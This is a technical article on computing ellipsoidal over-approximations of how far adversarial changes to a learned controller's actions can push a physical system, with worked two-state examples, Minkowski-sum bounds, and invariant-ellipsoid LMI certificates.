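# Ellipsoidal bounds on how far altered actions can push a system run by a learned controller

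## What is being bounded when an adversary changes a controller's actions?

An ellipsoidal bound on altered actions is a region, shaped like a stretched or flattened ball, that contains every deviation an adversary can cause in a physical system by changing the commands its controller sends. Engineers use such bounds to check in advance whether tampering could, for example, make two vehicles collide or push a grid voltage out of range. The calculation starts from a model of the system, a controller and a limit on the changes. It produces a certificate, which consists of a matrix and a few numbers that anyone can use to check that the bound holds under its stated assumptions.

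No single method with an agreed name does all of this for learned controllers. Researchers have only partly combined the four fields involved: ellipsoidal calculus for the sets, secure control for the attack models, neural-network verification for the networks, and statistical certification for sampled data.

### The loop and the adversary

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that together with future inputs determines how the plant will move. At each time step, a controller reads the state and sends an action u, and the plant moves to a new state x⁺. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the controller as a function π from state to action and treat "feedback controller" and "policy" as synonyms. A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, fitted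 to data or trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. For model-free reinforcement learning, which needs no model of the plant, Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee about the running system. Any guarantee has to come from a separate analysis of the policy and plant together.

*Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) models three vehicles that should travel 1 metre apart at 60 km/h. The five state entries are the errors in the two gaps and in the three speeds. The actions are the three accelerations, updated every half second. Part of each command comes from on-board radar or lidar, and part depends on a wireless network. In the simulation, an adversary falsifies the networked part after 25 seconds. The two rear vehicles collide, even though that part can never exceed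 about 1 metre per second squared in either direction.

The action perturbation a is the difference between the action the plant receives and the action the controller chose. A large enough perturbation can push most plants anywhere, so there is little to compute without a limit on a. A convenient limit is an ellipsoid, the set of all a with aᵀS⁻¹a ≤ 1 for some positive definite matrix S. This set is called the action region. Hardware limits, such as an engine's maximum torque, may justify it. A confidence region, which contains a random quantity with a stated probability, may also suggest it. But an adversary does not draw a at random, so a confidence region can serve as the action region only if something, such as a check on incoming commands, keeps a inside it.

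Research on secure control usually assumes that the adversary knows a good deal about the system. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assume as a worst case that the adversary knows the plant, the controller and the alarm system, and can add signals to the actuator or sensor channel, an attack known as false data injection.

Related work in reinforcement learning aims to preserve reward rather than bound the state. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) add a perturbation to every action, with each component within ±ε, which they say can come from attacks, control errors or the gap between simulation and reality. They train the policy to keep as much expected reward as possible under the worst such perturbation. This does not limit which states the system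 can reach, so a vehicle could lose little reward on average and still hit the vehicle in front once.

### Added and replaced actions

Take a linear plant, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where w stands for outside disturbances, and let the policy be a linear feedback law u = Kx. Suppose the adversary adds a to the controller's output and the controller goes on responding to the state:

x⁺ = Ax + B(Kx + a) + w

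The same system without the attack, from the same start and under the same disturbances, follows a course x̄ with x̄⁺ = (A + BK)x̄ + w. The residual e is the attacked state minus the unattacked one, e = x − x̄. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

e⁺ = (A + BK)e + Ba, with e = 0 when the attack begins.

The disturbance and x̄ have both dropped out because the system is linear. Anand and colleagues also use linearity when they split a loop's response into parts due to the reference signal, the initial condition and the attack. With a nonlinear plant or policy, the cancellation fails, and e⁺ depends on the state the system was in as well as on e.

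Running the equation forward, the residual after k steps is

Ba(k−1) + (A + BK)Ba(k−2) + … + (A + BK)ᵏ⁻¹Ba(0).

If every eigenvalue of A + BK has magnitude below 1, the effect of each perturbation fades over time, so bounded perturbations can cause only a bounded residual however long the attack lasts.

Now suppose the adversary discards the controller's command and sends an action b instead. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues describe actuator attacks in this way. Then x⁺ = Ax + Bb + w, and

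e⁺ = Ae + B(b − Kx̄).

The gain K now multiplies only the unattacked trajectory, so no term corrects e, which evolves under the open-loop matrix A. Substituting a = b − Kx recovers the earlier form, but the bound then applies to b instead of a, so b stays in a fixed region while a grows with the state.

A one-dimensional plant shows the difference between adding to the controller's action and replacing it. Let x⁺ = 1.2x + u with K = −0.7, so that A + BK = 0.5, and suppose the state stays at zero without an attack. If the adversary adds a perturbation of size at most 1, the residual never exceeds 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 in size. If the adversary instead replaces the action with a constant 1, the residual is 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + …, which is about 26 after ten steps and 187 after twenty. It grows without limit, so no ellipsoid can bound it for all time.

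Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues state as a general rule that the reachable set is unbounded if the open-loop plant is unstable, and may be bounded or unbounded if the plant's largest eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, avoid unbounded sets by assuming a plant that returns to rest when the input is zero.

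The meaning of "open loop" depends on which signals the adversary controls. With no feedback, a lasting difference in acceleration commands would make the gap between two vehicles drift without bound. In the platoon model, the adversary controls only the networked commands, so the radar-based feedback keeps working. Its gains are included in the matrix used as A, and a bound exists.

Nie and colleagues recount an earlier formulation that covers intermediate cases, in which the plant receives a blend of the controller's action and the adversary's. If the adversary's share is β, the closed-loop matrix becomes A + (1 − β)BK, so a feedback law that stabilises the plant when β = 0 may fail to do so when β = 1/2.

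Even an adversary that can only add to the controller's action can cancel the feedback by choosing a = −Kx. In the one-dimensional example, this works only while 0.7|x| ≤ 1, because further out the controller's command is larger than anything the adversary may add. This assumes the actuator can deliver the larger command. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2019), in *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems*, study the case where the adversary and controller share one limited actuator range, with a fraction α going to the adversary and the rest to the controller. For plants whose dominant eigenvalue ρ is real and at least 1, they prove that no control law can keep the state in a bounded target region once α exceeds 1/(1 + ρ).

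In one dimension, a perturbation of size a shifts the state by a, the plant enlarges this to ρa by the next step, and the controller needs a range of at least ρa to cancel it. For ρ = 1.2, the controller can therefore tolerate an adversary with at most 45 per cent of their combined range. In the example, the controller needs a range of 1.4 against the adversary's 1, which gives the adversary 42 per cent, so the bound of 2 narrowly holds. The theorem covers every control law, so better training cannot raise the limit.

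### Changed observations

An adversary may leave the actions alone and falsify what the controller reads. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) notes that such an attack alters the observations but not the true state. It affects the plant only through the policy. If the controller receives x + s in place of x, the linear law outputs K(x + s), and the residual follows e⁺ = (A + BK)e + BKs. This is equivalent to perturbing the action by a = Ks. For a general policy the equivalent perturbation is π(x + s) − π(x), so its size depends on how steeply the policy's output changes near x. If that output is capped, no reading can push the action past the cap.

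*Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (Pantazis, Boelen and Chong, 2026) includes both kinds of attack in one model of a power grid. In the model, household inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, adjust their reactive power according to the local voltage. A false actuator signal changes the injected power, and therefore the voltages, before any controller responds. A false voltage reading first has to pass through the inverter's response curve, which in the common design is flat around the target voltage and levels off at both ends.

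This also affects which quantities one should bound. Pantazis and colleagues keep the controller state inside an invariant ellipsoid, which it cannot leave under any permitted attack or disturbance. They also need conditions for the voltages and the injected power, because the actuator attack enters those quantities directly and a bound on the state alone would miss that effect.

Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues use a coarser model that covers any attack, whether on sensors or commands, that alters the input. This approach is sound as long as its region of actions contains every action the attack can produce, but the region may also contain actions that no falsified reading could cause.

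### Why the bound must lie outside

Althoff, Frehse and Girard, in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define reachability analysis as computing the set of states a system can reach from all initial states and for all admissible inputs and parameters. For the residual, the initial state is zero and the inputs are the action perturbations, so the residual reachable set is the set of all residuals that some permitted sequence of perturbations can produce. Computing this set exactly is generally infeasible, even for linear plants, so the practical goal is an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable residual and possibly others.

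An ellipsoid that contains every reachable state can prove that a system is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the ellipsoid contains no dangerous states, none of the permitted attacks can reach one. If it does contain some, they may lie in the part of the ellipsoid that the system can't reach. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* (Murguia, Shames and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of each case for a plant with three sensors. When the adversary controls only the first sensor, the distance between the ellipsoid and the dangerous region is 8.07, which proves safety. When the adversary controls the first two, the distance is −2.38, which means that the ellipsoid overlaps the region and that whether a real attack could get there remains open.

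An inner approximation has the opposite use. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues simulated 10,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each and plotted the points they reached. Every plotted point is reachable, so one dangerous point would prove that an attack exists. A plot without dangerous points doesn't rule out an attack, because an adversary would look for harmful sequences that weren't simulated.

Neural network verification follows the same convention. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, treats a plant and its neural policy as a single map from one state to the next. It then computes a "sound enclosure" of all the map's possible outputs for a given set of starting states.

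### Two meanings of "residual"

"Residual reachable set" is not a standard name. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues use the term "attack-induced reachable set", and Murguia and colleagues use "stealthy reachable set" when the adversary must also avoid setting off an alarm. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) bounds the reachable set of the estimation error, which is the gap between the true state and the controller's estimate of it. Papers often write this error as e too, but the residual is the gap between the true state and the state the plant would have reached without the attack.

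In secure control, "residual" already means the gap between a measured output and the output a model predicts, which an alarm compares with a threshold. The full name "detector residual" avoids confusion, because the two quantities can behave quite differently. Anand and colleagues describe a system of seven water tanks in which the operator measures the level in tank 1 but cares about tank 6. An adversary tampers with the pump command, and the level in tank 6 moves well away from its target while the detector signal at tank 1 stays under the alarm threshold.

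### Why ellipsoids

An ellipsoid centred at zero is the set of all e with eᵀQ⁻¹e ≤ 1, where the positive definite matrix Q is called the shape matrix. The ellipsoid's axes point along the eigenvectors of Q, and half the length of each axis is the square root of the matching eigenvalue. Many papers use the inverse of Q instead, usually called P. Escudero and colleagues call that inverse the "shape matrix", so a larger matrix in their paper means a smaller set.

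One symmetric matrix describes the whole set, and for the platoon's five states it contains fifteen distinct numbers, however long the attack lasts. Safety checks are also short calculations, because the ellipsoid extends exactly √(hᵀQh) in the direction of a unit vector h. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) uses this formula to test whether an ellipsoid fits inside a region with flat sides. If the unattacked vehicles are at their target gap of 1 metre, the first gap cannot close as long as √Q₁₁ is below 1 metre.

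Linear maps also send ellipsoids to ellipsoids. The matrix A + BK maps the ellipsoid with shape matrix Q exactly onto the one with shape matrix (A + BK)Q(A + BK)ᵀ. Ellipsoids are common in related subjects too. *Generalized Ellipsoids* (2024) mentions the confidence regions of Gaussian distributions and the level sets of quadratic Lyapunov functions, the energy-like functions that control theorists use to prove stability. If a policy draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution, the natural confidence region for the action is an ellipsoid whose shape matrix is a multiple of the covariance.

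The overestimation starts with the action region. Separate limits on each actuator form a box, and any ellipsoid that contains the box also includes actions outside those limits. For m actuators, the ellipsoid Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues use extends √m times as far as the box along each axis, or about 1.7 times as far for three vehicles.

Addition causes more trouble because, according to the Ellipsoidal Toolbox's *Ellipsoidal Calculus*, sums, differences and intersections of ellipsoids are not in general ellipsoids, and the software has to replace them with outer or inner ellipsoids. *Sparse Spectrahedral Shadows for State Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes ellipsoids as an efficient representation whose drawback is this loss of accuracy. It compares ellipsoids with zonotopes, flat-sided sets symmetric about a centre, which remain zonotopes under both linear maps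 and sums but cannot reproduce a curved boundary exactly. The residual equation contains a sum at every step, because the loop carries the old ellipsoid forward and the adversary can add anything in the image of the action region under B. An ellipsoidal bound built this way therefore has some slack at each step.

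## How is the ellipsoid built up step by step?

The method builds an ellipsoidal bound over a fixed number of steps by repeating one calculation at each step. The residual follows e⁺ = Me + Ba, where M = A + BK if the adversary adds to the controller's action. If an ellipsoid with shape matrix Q contains every residual so far, the next residual is the sum of a point in the ellipsoid with shape matrix MQMᵀ and a point in the ellipsoid with shape matrix BSBᵀ, which is the image of the action region. The set of all such sums, called the Minkowski sum, is convex but usually not an ellipsoid, so the method encloses it in a new ellipsoid and repeats the calculation from there.

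*Basics of Reachability Analysis*, a chapter of the Ellipsoidal Toolbox's manual, notes that the reachable set is the same whether an adversary reacts to the state or fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance.

### An ellipsoid around a sum

Write Q₁ = MQMᵀ and Q₂ = BSBᵀ. For every λ strictly between 0 and 1, the ellipsoid with shape matrix

Q⁺ = Q₁/λ + Q₂/(1 − λ)

contains the whole sum. To prove this, compare how far the sets extend in an arbitrary direction h. The two original ellipsoids extend p = √(hᵀQ₁h) and q = √(hᵀQ₂h). Their furthest points add, so the sum extends exactly p + q. The new ellipsoid extends √(p²/λ + q²/(1 − λ)), which is never less than p + q because

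p²/λ + q²/(1 − λ) − (p + q)² = ((1 − λ)p − λq)² / (λ(1 − λ)) ≥ 0.

If one closed convex set extends at least as far as another in every direction, it contains the other, and this completes the proof.

When the system has fewer actuators than states, BSBᵀ has no inverse and its ellipsoid is flat. The Ellipsoidal Toolbox manual handles this case by defining an ellipsoid through its extents instead of Q⁻¹. The proof uses only extents, so it also holds for flat ellipsoids.

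Halder (2018), in *On the Parameterized Computation of Minimum Volume Outer Ellipsoid of Minkowski Sum*, traces one version of the formula to a 1973 book by Schweppe and shows that several later versions differ only in how they write the free parameter.

### Choosing λ

Every λ gives a valid bound, so the choice affects only the size and shape of the ellipsoid. A common aim is to minimise the trace of Q⁺, which is the sum of the squared half-lengths of its axes. If t₁ and t₂ are the traces of Q₁ and Q₂, the trace of Q⁺ is t₁/λ + t₂/(1 − λ). Setting p = √t₁ and q = √t₂ in the identity above shows that this is at least (√t₁ + √t₂)². It reaches that value when the squared term is zero, which happens at

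λ = √t₁ / (√t₁ + √t₂).

The other usual aim is to minimise the volume, but no such simple formula exists for this in general. Halder proves that the best value is the only positive root of a polynomial equation and gives an iteration that converges to it from any positive starting guess. For four random ellipses, solving the equation for one pair at a time took 0.009 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for a general convex optimiser, and the areas agreed to within 0.0001. *Smallest Ellipsoid Containing p-Sum of Ellipsoids with Application to Reachability Analysis* (2018) applies the same kind of iteration to the reachable sets of discrete-time linear systems.

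Volume can be a poor guide to safety because it falls to zero as soon as one axis does, however long the others are. For this reason, Asselborn, Groß and Stursberg minimise the trace when they design a controller in *Control of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems using Ellipsoidal Reachability Calculus*. The trace, however, depends on units. If some states are positions and others are speeds, measuring time in minutes instead of seconds rescales only the speeds, which can change the λ that minimises the trace. The volume-optimal λ stays the same, because a change of units multiplies every volume by the same factor. Anyone using the trace should therefore first scale the states so that a deviation of one unit matters equally in each.

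### A two-step example

Take a residual with two entries, e₁ and e₂, and let

M = diag(0.9, 0.5), B = (1, 1)ᵀ, |a| ≤ 0.1, with e = 0 at the start.

The action region has S = 0.01. After one step, the residual lies on the segment between (−0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). This segment is a flat ellipsoid whose shape matrix has all four entries equal to 0.01, so no larger ellipsoid is needed to enclose it at this step.

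In the second step, MQMᵀ has diagonal entries 0.0081 and 0.0025 and off-diagonal entries 0.0045. Its trace is 0.0106, and the trace of BSBᵀ is 0.02. The trace-optimal λ is therefore

√0.0106 / (√0.0106 + √0.02) ≈ 0.421.

The resulting shape matrix has diagonal entries 0.0365 and 0.0232 and off-diagonal entries 0.0280. The half-widths are the square roots of the diagonal entries, about 0.191 for e₁ and 0.152 for e₂.

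The exact half-widths are 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.190 and 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.150, which the adversary reaches by choosing a = 0.1 both times. The true reachable set is a parallelogram with corners at ±(0.19, 0.15) and ±(0.01, 0.05). The ellipse passes through all four corners. Its half-widths are less than 2 per cent larger than the exact ones, but its area is 59 per cent larger than the parallelogram's.

Most of the extra area lies along the parallelogram's long sides, which matters if the danger depends on the difference between the two entries. Suppose the entries were the position errors of two vehicles. The same perturbation moves both vehicles together, so e₁ − e₂ can never exceed 0.04, but the ellipse allows values up to 0.062.

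For a linear system, the exact extent in any single direction needs no ellipsoid at all. Extents add under Minkowski sums, so after k steps the residual can extend in direction h by exactly

√(hᵀBSBᵀh) + √(hᵀMBSBᵀMᵀh) + … + √(hᵀMᵏ⁻¹BSBᵀ(Mᵏ⁻¹)ᵀh).

Hashemi and Ruths (2020), in *Generalized Outer Bounds on the Finite Geometric Sum of Ellipsoids*, extend this to a formula for every boundary point of the sum. An engineer with one flat safety limit should use the exact extent. An ellipsoid is useful when later calculations need the whole set in compact form, for example as the starting set of another analysis or a constraint in controller design.

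### Ellipsoids that touch the true set

The proof also shows that the bound is exact in direction h when (1 − λ)p = λq, or λ = p/(p + q). The new ellipsoid then touches the true sum in that direction, and Kurzhanski and Varaiya call it tight. In the example, the ellipse touches the sum along e₁ when λ = 0.09/0.19 ≈ 0.474, which gives half-widths of 0.190 and 0.156. It touches along e₂ when λ = 1/3, which gives 0.198 and 0.150. Any reachable residual lies in both ellipses, so together they give the exact half-widths of 0.190 and 0.150.

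Intersecting ellipsoids built for more directions removes more of the excess. Each ellipsoid extends only as far as the plane that touches the true set in its own direction, and a closed convex set is the intersection of the half-spaces behind all such planes. Kurzhanski and Varaiya (2002) point out in *Reachability under State Constraints* that earlier work mostly computed a single ellipsoid with suboptimal volume, whereas a family of tight ellipsoids represents the reachable set of a linear system exactly. A finite number of them gives an approximation that is still a valid bound. In *On ellipsoidal techniques for reachability analysis*, Kurzhanski and Varaiya describe a matching family that touches the true set from the inside and whose union is the exact set.

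The formula for λ can fail when an ellipsoid is flat. In the example, the perturbation has no effect in the direction (1, −1), so q = 0 and the formula gives λ = 1, which makes the second term of Q⁺ infinite. Values of λ just below 1 bring the bound in this direction arbitrarily close to the exact 0.04, but they make the ellipse very long. At λ = 0.99, the bound on e₁ − e₂ is 0.0402, while the half-width in e₁ has grown to about 1.

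Keeping an ellipsoid tight over many steps requires the right sequence of directions. Since hᵀMe = (Mᵀh)ᵀe, the next ellipsoid can touch the true set in direction h only if the current one touches it in direction Mᵀh. *Basics of Reachability Analysis* therefore updates the direction by h⁺ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹h, assuming M is invertible. Kurzhanski and Varaiya call the corresponding paths in continuous time "good" curves. Along these curves, each ellipsoid can be computed from the one before, whereas an arbitrary sequence of directions would require recalculating from time zero at every step.

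The touching points also give the worst attacks. To reach the boundary in the chosen direction, the adversary applies a = SBᵀh⁺/√(h⁺ᵀBSBᵀh⁺) at each step.

In the example M is diagonal, so the directions along e₁ and e₂ never turn. All others turn towards e₂, and after ten steps (1, 1) has become roughly (2.9, 1024), so directions that start evenly spread end up bunched together. If only the last step matters, it is better to choose the directions at that step and work backwards by multiplying by Mᵀ, which also avoids the inverse.

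### How the slack builds up

When a calculation uses a single ellipsoid, each step adds excess to a set that already contains the excess from earlier steps. Le Guernic (2006) calls this accumulation of error the "wrapping effect" in slides on reachability with zonotopes. In the example, choosing the trace-optimal λ at every step overestimates the half-width in e₂ by 1.6 per cent after two steps, 13 per cent after five and 35 per cent after ten. The overestimate in e₁ is only 3.4 per cent after ten steps, because the trace gives most weight to the longest axis. The table compares several ellipses after ten steps.

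| Set after ten steps | Half-width in e₁ | Half-width in e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | 0.651 | 0.200 |
| Ellipse with trace-optimal λ at every step | 0.673 | 0.269 |
| One trace-optimal fit to all ten terms | 0.656 | 0.274 |
| Ellipse touching the true set along e₁ | 0.651 | 0.300 |
| Ellipse touching the true set along e₂ | 1.995 | 0.200 |

The ellipse that touches along e₂ is exact in that direction and three times too wide in the other. Hashemi and Ruths warn that many tight ellipsoids are misleading in this way and recommend using the trace to find a representative one.

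The residual after k steps is a sum of k terms, each from a known ellipsoid, so a single ellipsoid can be fitted around the whole sum instead of a new one at every step. If the terms have shape matrices Q₁, …, Qₖ, then the ellipsoid with shape matrix Q₁/α₁ + … + Qₖ/αₖ contains the sum for any positive weights α₁, …, αₖ that add up to 1. Its trace is smallest when each weight is proportional to the square root of that term's trace. In the example, this lowers the trace after ten steps from 0.526 to 0.505. The step-by-step method does worse because it minimises the trace at each step without accounting for how M changes the ellipsoid afterwards. Here M shrinks e₂ much faster than e₁, so extra width in e₂ adds little to the trace in later steps.

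Even the single fit does not always give the smallest possible ellipsoid. Hashemi and Ruths show that their formula is optimal only among weighted sums of the original shape matrices, and that adding a suitable correction matrix can reduce the trace further. With three or more terms, the trace-optimal ellipsoid may not touch the true set anywhere.

*Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) addresses the short-sighted choice of parameters in a more general setting by treating the bounding sets' free parameters as the inputs of a control problem and optimising them over the whole trajectory.

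### Time-varying systems, offsets and noise

The recursion needs little change when the matrices vary with time. Each step simply uses the current M, B and S, and its own λ:

Qₖ₊₁ = MₖQₖMₖᵀ/λₖ + BₖSₖBₖᵀ/(1 − λₖ).

Kurzhanskiy and Varaiya (2007), in *Ellipsoidal Techniques for Reachability Analysis of Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, give recurrences of this kind for tight inner and outer ellipsoids. They also allow the initial state to lie anywhere in an ellipsoid, so an analysis of the residual can start partway through an attack, with Q₀ taken from an earlier bound. (Kurzhanskiy and Kurzhanski are different authors.)

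With a nonzero starting set, every step needs its own check, because the largest deviation may come early. If the residual starts at zero, the matrices are constant, and the action region includes zero, then the adversary can always wait before acting. The true set after ten steps therefore contains all the earlier ones, and a bound for the last step covers the whole attack.

If the action region has its centre at ā instead of zero, the ellipsoid for the residual has a moving centre c, which follows

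c⁺ = Mc + Bā.

The shape matrix follows the same recursion as before. If a in the example ranges from 0 to 0.2 instead of from −0.1 to 0.1, the same ellipse is centred at (0.19, 0.15) after two steps, so e₁ lies between −0.001 and 0.381. The exact range is 0 to 0.38.

An offset also arises when the adversary replaces the controller's action with b. The residual then follows e⁺ = Ae + B(b − Kx̄), so A replaces M in the recursion. If b lies in an ellipsoid centred at zero, b − Kx̄ lies in one centred at −Kx̄. The recursion can therefore be run for a fixed number of steps if the unattacked trajectory x̄ is known, even when the plant is unstable and no bound on the residual holds for all time.

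Process noise, which cancels out of the residual of a linear system, returns when the comparison is with a noise-free prediction. If the noise lies in an ellipsoid with shape matrix W, each step has three terms:

Q⁺ = MQMᵀ/α₁ + BSBᵀ/α₂ + W/α₃, with α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1.

Asselborn and colleagues use a sum of this kind with a further term for linearisation error.

Bounding the effects of noise and of the attack separately can give a tighter ellipsoid. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017) do this in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* and then add the two ellipsoids. They keep the number of ellipsoid fits low because each one loosens the bound. In their two-state example, the result was slightly tighter than a bound from linear matrix inequalities. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so they cut it off at a chosen probability, which they stress is not the probability that the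 state stays inside the ellipsoid.

*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar split for plants whose state changes continuously between samples. It bounds the states reachable in the first short interval separately from the later effect of the inputs.

Weighted sums also handle separate limits on each actuator. If |aᵢ| ≤ sᵢ, the box of permitted perturbations is a sum of segments, and each segment is a flat ellipsoid. B maps segment i to a flat ellipsoid with shape matrix sᵢ²bᵢbᵢᵀ, where bᵢ is column i of B. Kurzhanski and Varaiya use flat ellipsoids to extend their method to box-shaped limits. Giving the m segments equal weights reproduces the ellipsoid that Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues draw around the box. Optimising the weights gives the same or a smaller trace at that step.

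No rounding is needed if the limit applies to the attack's total energy instead of to each perturbation. *Reachability Analysis for Design Optimization* (2026) describes the continuous-time case, in which the reachable set is exactly an ellipsoid. Its axes come from the eigenvectors of the reachability Gramian, a matrix that accumulates the effect of inputs over time. In the two-step example, the budget a(0)² + a(1)² ≤ 0.02 gives exactly the ellipse for λ = 1/2. Limiting each perturbation to 0.1 keeps the attack within that budget, but the budget has to grow with the number of steps. After 100 steps, the resulting half-width in e₁ is 2.29, although the true half-width stays below 1.

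### Cost per step

For a system with n states, the main cost is multiplying n × n matrices to form MQMᵀ, which takes on the order of n³ operations with standard methods. The trace-optimal λ adds almost nothing. Kurzhanskiy and Varaiya (2006), in *Ellipsoidal Toolbox*, put the cost of k steps with L directions at

k(L(8n³ + 4n² + 2n) + 2n²)

operations. For five states, that is 1,160 operations per step with one direction. For fifty states it is about a million, and each doubling of n multiplies the cost by roughly eight. The cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps, because the shape matrix stays the same size.

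Listing the corners of the exact set takes far more computation. With five states and one actuator, the exact set can have 463,052 corners after fifty steps, while the ellipsoid still needs only fifteen numbers.

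## How can one ellipsoid be proved to hold for all time?

The step-by-step calculation produces a new ellipsoid at every step, so it cannot cover an attack of unlimited length. An invariant ellipsoid can, because once the residual is inside, no permitted perturbation can make it leave. Escudero and colleagues note that any such ellipsoid must contain the reachable set. An attack starts at e = 0, which lies inside every ellipsoid centred at zero, so the residual starts inside and stays there.

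### The induction

Let V(e) = eᵀPe, where P is the inverse of the shape matrix Q, so that the ellipsoid is the set where V(e) ≤ 1. Suppose that some λ strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

V(e⁺) ≤ λV(e) + (1 − λ)aᵀS⁻¹a

for every e and every a, where e⁺ = Me + Ba as before. If V(e) ≤ 1 and a lies in the action region, the right-hand side is at most λ + (1 − λ) = 1, so V(e⁺) ≤ 1 too. V is zero when the attack begins, so by induction it never exceeds 1.

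The proof needs only that a stays in the action region at every step. If a leaves the region for a while and then returns, the residual may end up outside the ellipsoid, but it drifts back. Applying the inequality k times gives

V(e(k)) − 1 ≤ λᵏ(V(e(0)) − 1).

With λ = 0.9, a residual that starts on the boundary of an ellipsoid twice as large will be inside one 1.17 times as large after twenty steps.

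### From the proof to a matrix inequality

To find a suitable P, move everything in the first inequality to one side. The result is a quadratic expression in e and a together, and it is non-negative for all e and a exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite:

[ λP − MᵀPM, −MᵀPB ; −BᵀPM, (1 − λ)S⁻¹ − BᵀPB ] ⪰ 0.

The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, and X ⪰ Y means that X − Y is positive semidefinite. For a fixed λ, every block depends linearly on P, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a constraint that convex optimisation can handle. A solver can therefore find the smallest-volume ellipsoid whose matrix P satisfies the condition.

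The same condition has a more geometric form in terms of Q. The Schur complement is a rule for eliminating one block of a matrix while keeping track of whether the whole is positive semidefinite. Write N = [M, B] for the two matrices side by side, and D for the block-diagonal matrix with blocks λP and (1 − λ)S⁻¹. The LMI is then D − NᵀPN ⪰ 0. By the Schur complement, this holds exactly when

[ D, Nᵀ ; N, Q ] ⪰ 0,

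because eliminating the block Q = P⁻¹ gives back D − NᵀPN. Eliminating D instead leaves Q − ND⁻¹Nᵀ ⪰ 0, which multiplies out to

Q ⪰ MQMᵀ/λ + BSBᵀ/(1 − λ).

The right-hand side is the shape matrix Q⁺ from the step-by-step method. An ellipsoid is therefore certified as invariant when applying one step of that method to it gives an ellipsoid that fits inside the original.

Replacing ⪰ with an equals sign gives a discrete Lyapunov equation, which is linear in Q and needs no optimiser. Dogadin, Peregudin and Shirokih (2024), in *Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Systems under Bounded Disturbances*, write its solution as a series. In the present notation it is

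Q = (BSBᵀ + MBSBᵀMᵀ/λ + M²BSBᵀ(M²)ᵀ/λ² + …)/(1 − λ).

The series converges when λ is larger than the square of the largest eigenvalue magnitude of M. Its sum gives the smallest ellipsoid available at that λ. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any other Q that satisfies the inequality produces ellipsoids that can only shrink and that converge to the solution of the equation. The solution's ellipsoid must therefore lie inside the one defined by Q. So at a fixed λ, the same matrix minimizes both the trace and the ellipsoid's volume.

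### The two-state example, continued

In the example from the step-by-step method, M = diag(0.9, 0.5), B = (1, 1)ᵀ and S = 0.01. With mᵢ for the diagonal entries of M, the Lyapunov equation can be solved one entry at a time:

Qᵢⱼ = 0.01λ / ((1 − λ)(λ − mᵢmⱼ)).

The largest eigenvalue is 0.9, so λ must exceed its square, 0.81. At λ = 0.9, the diagonal entries are 1 and 0.138, which give half-widths of 1.00 and about 0.37, and the off-diagonal entry is 0.2. At λ = 0.85, the half-widths are about 1.19 and 0.31.

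| λ | Half-width in e₁ | Half-width in e₂ | Trace of Q | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 2.134 | 0.283 | 4.635 | 1.856 |
| 0.85 | 1.190 | 0.307 | 1.511 | 1.059 |
| 0.881 | 1.021 | 0.343 | 1.160 | 0.957 |
| 0.895 | 1.001 | 0.364 | 1.135 | 0.973 |
| 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.372 | 1.138 | 0.986 |
| 0.95 | 1.165 | 0.521 | 1.629 | 1.487 |

An adversary that always pushes in the same direction can bring the residual arbitrarily close to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 in e₁ and 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 in e₂. The ellipse for λ = 0.9 is therefore exact in e₁ but nearly twice as wide as necessary in e₂. The same λ applies to both states, and the value that suits the slow state e₁ is far from the 0.5 that would suit e₂ alone.

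For short attacks, the step-by-step method still gives a tighter bound. Starting from zero, the induction gives V ≤ 1 − λᵏ after k steps, so the ellipse for λ = 0.9 can be scaled down to a half-width of 0.807 in e₁ after ten steps, compared with 0.673 from the trace-optimal recursion.

### What the multipliers cost

Invariance itself asks for less than the inequality does. It requires V(e⁺) ≤ 1 only when e is in the ellipsoid and a is in the action region, whereas the inequality has to hold for all e and a, however large. Control theorists call this way of replacing a conditional statement with an unconditional one the S-procedure. It adds up the constraints with non-negative multipliers τ₁ and τ₂, chosen so that

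V(e⁺) − 1 ≤ τ₁(V(e) − 1) + τ₂(aᵀS⁻¹a − 1) for all e and a.

When both constraints hold, neither term on the right is positive, so the left-hand side isn't either. Setting e and a to zero shows that τ₁ + τ₂ can be at most 1. The condition still holds if we raise τ₂ until the sum is exactly 1, so we can write τ₁ = λ and τ₂ = 1 − λ. The multiplier λ therefore divides the allowance of 1 between the residual already present and the new perturbation.

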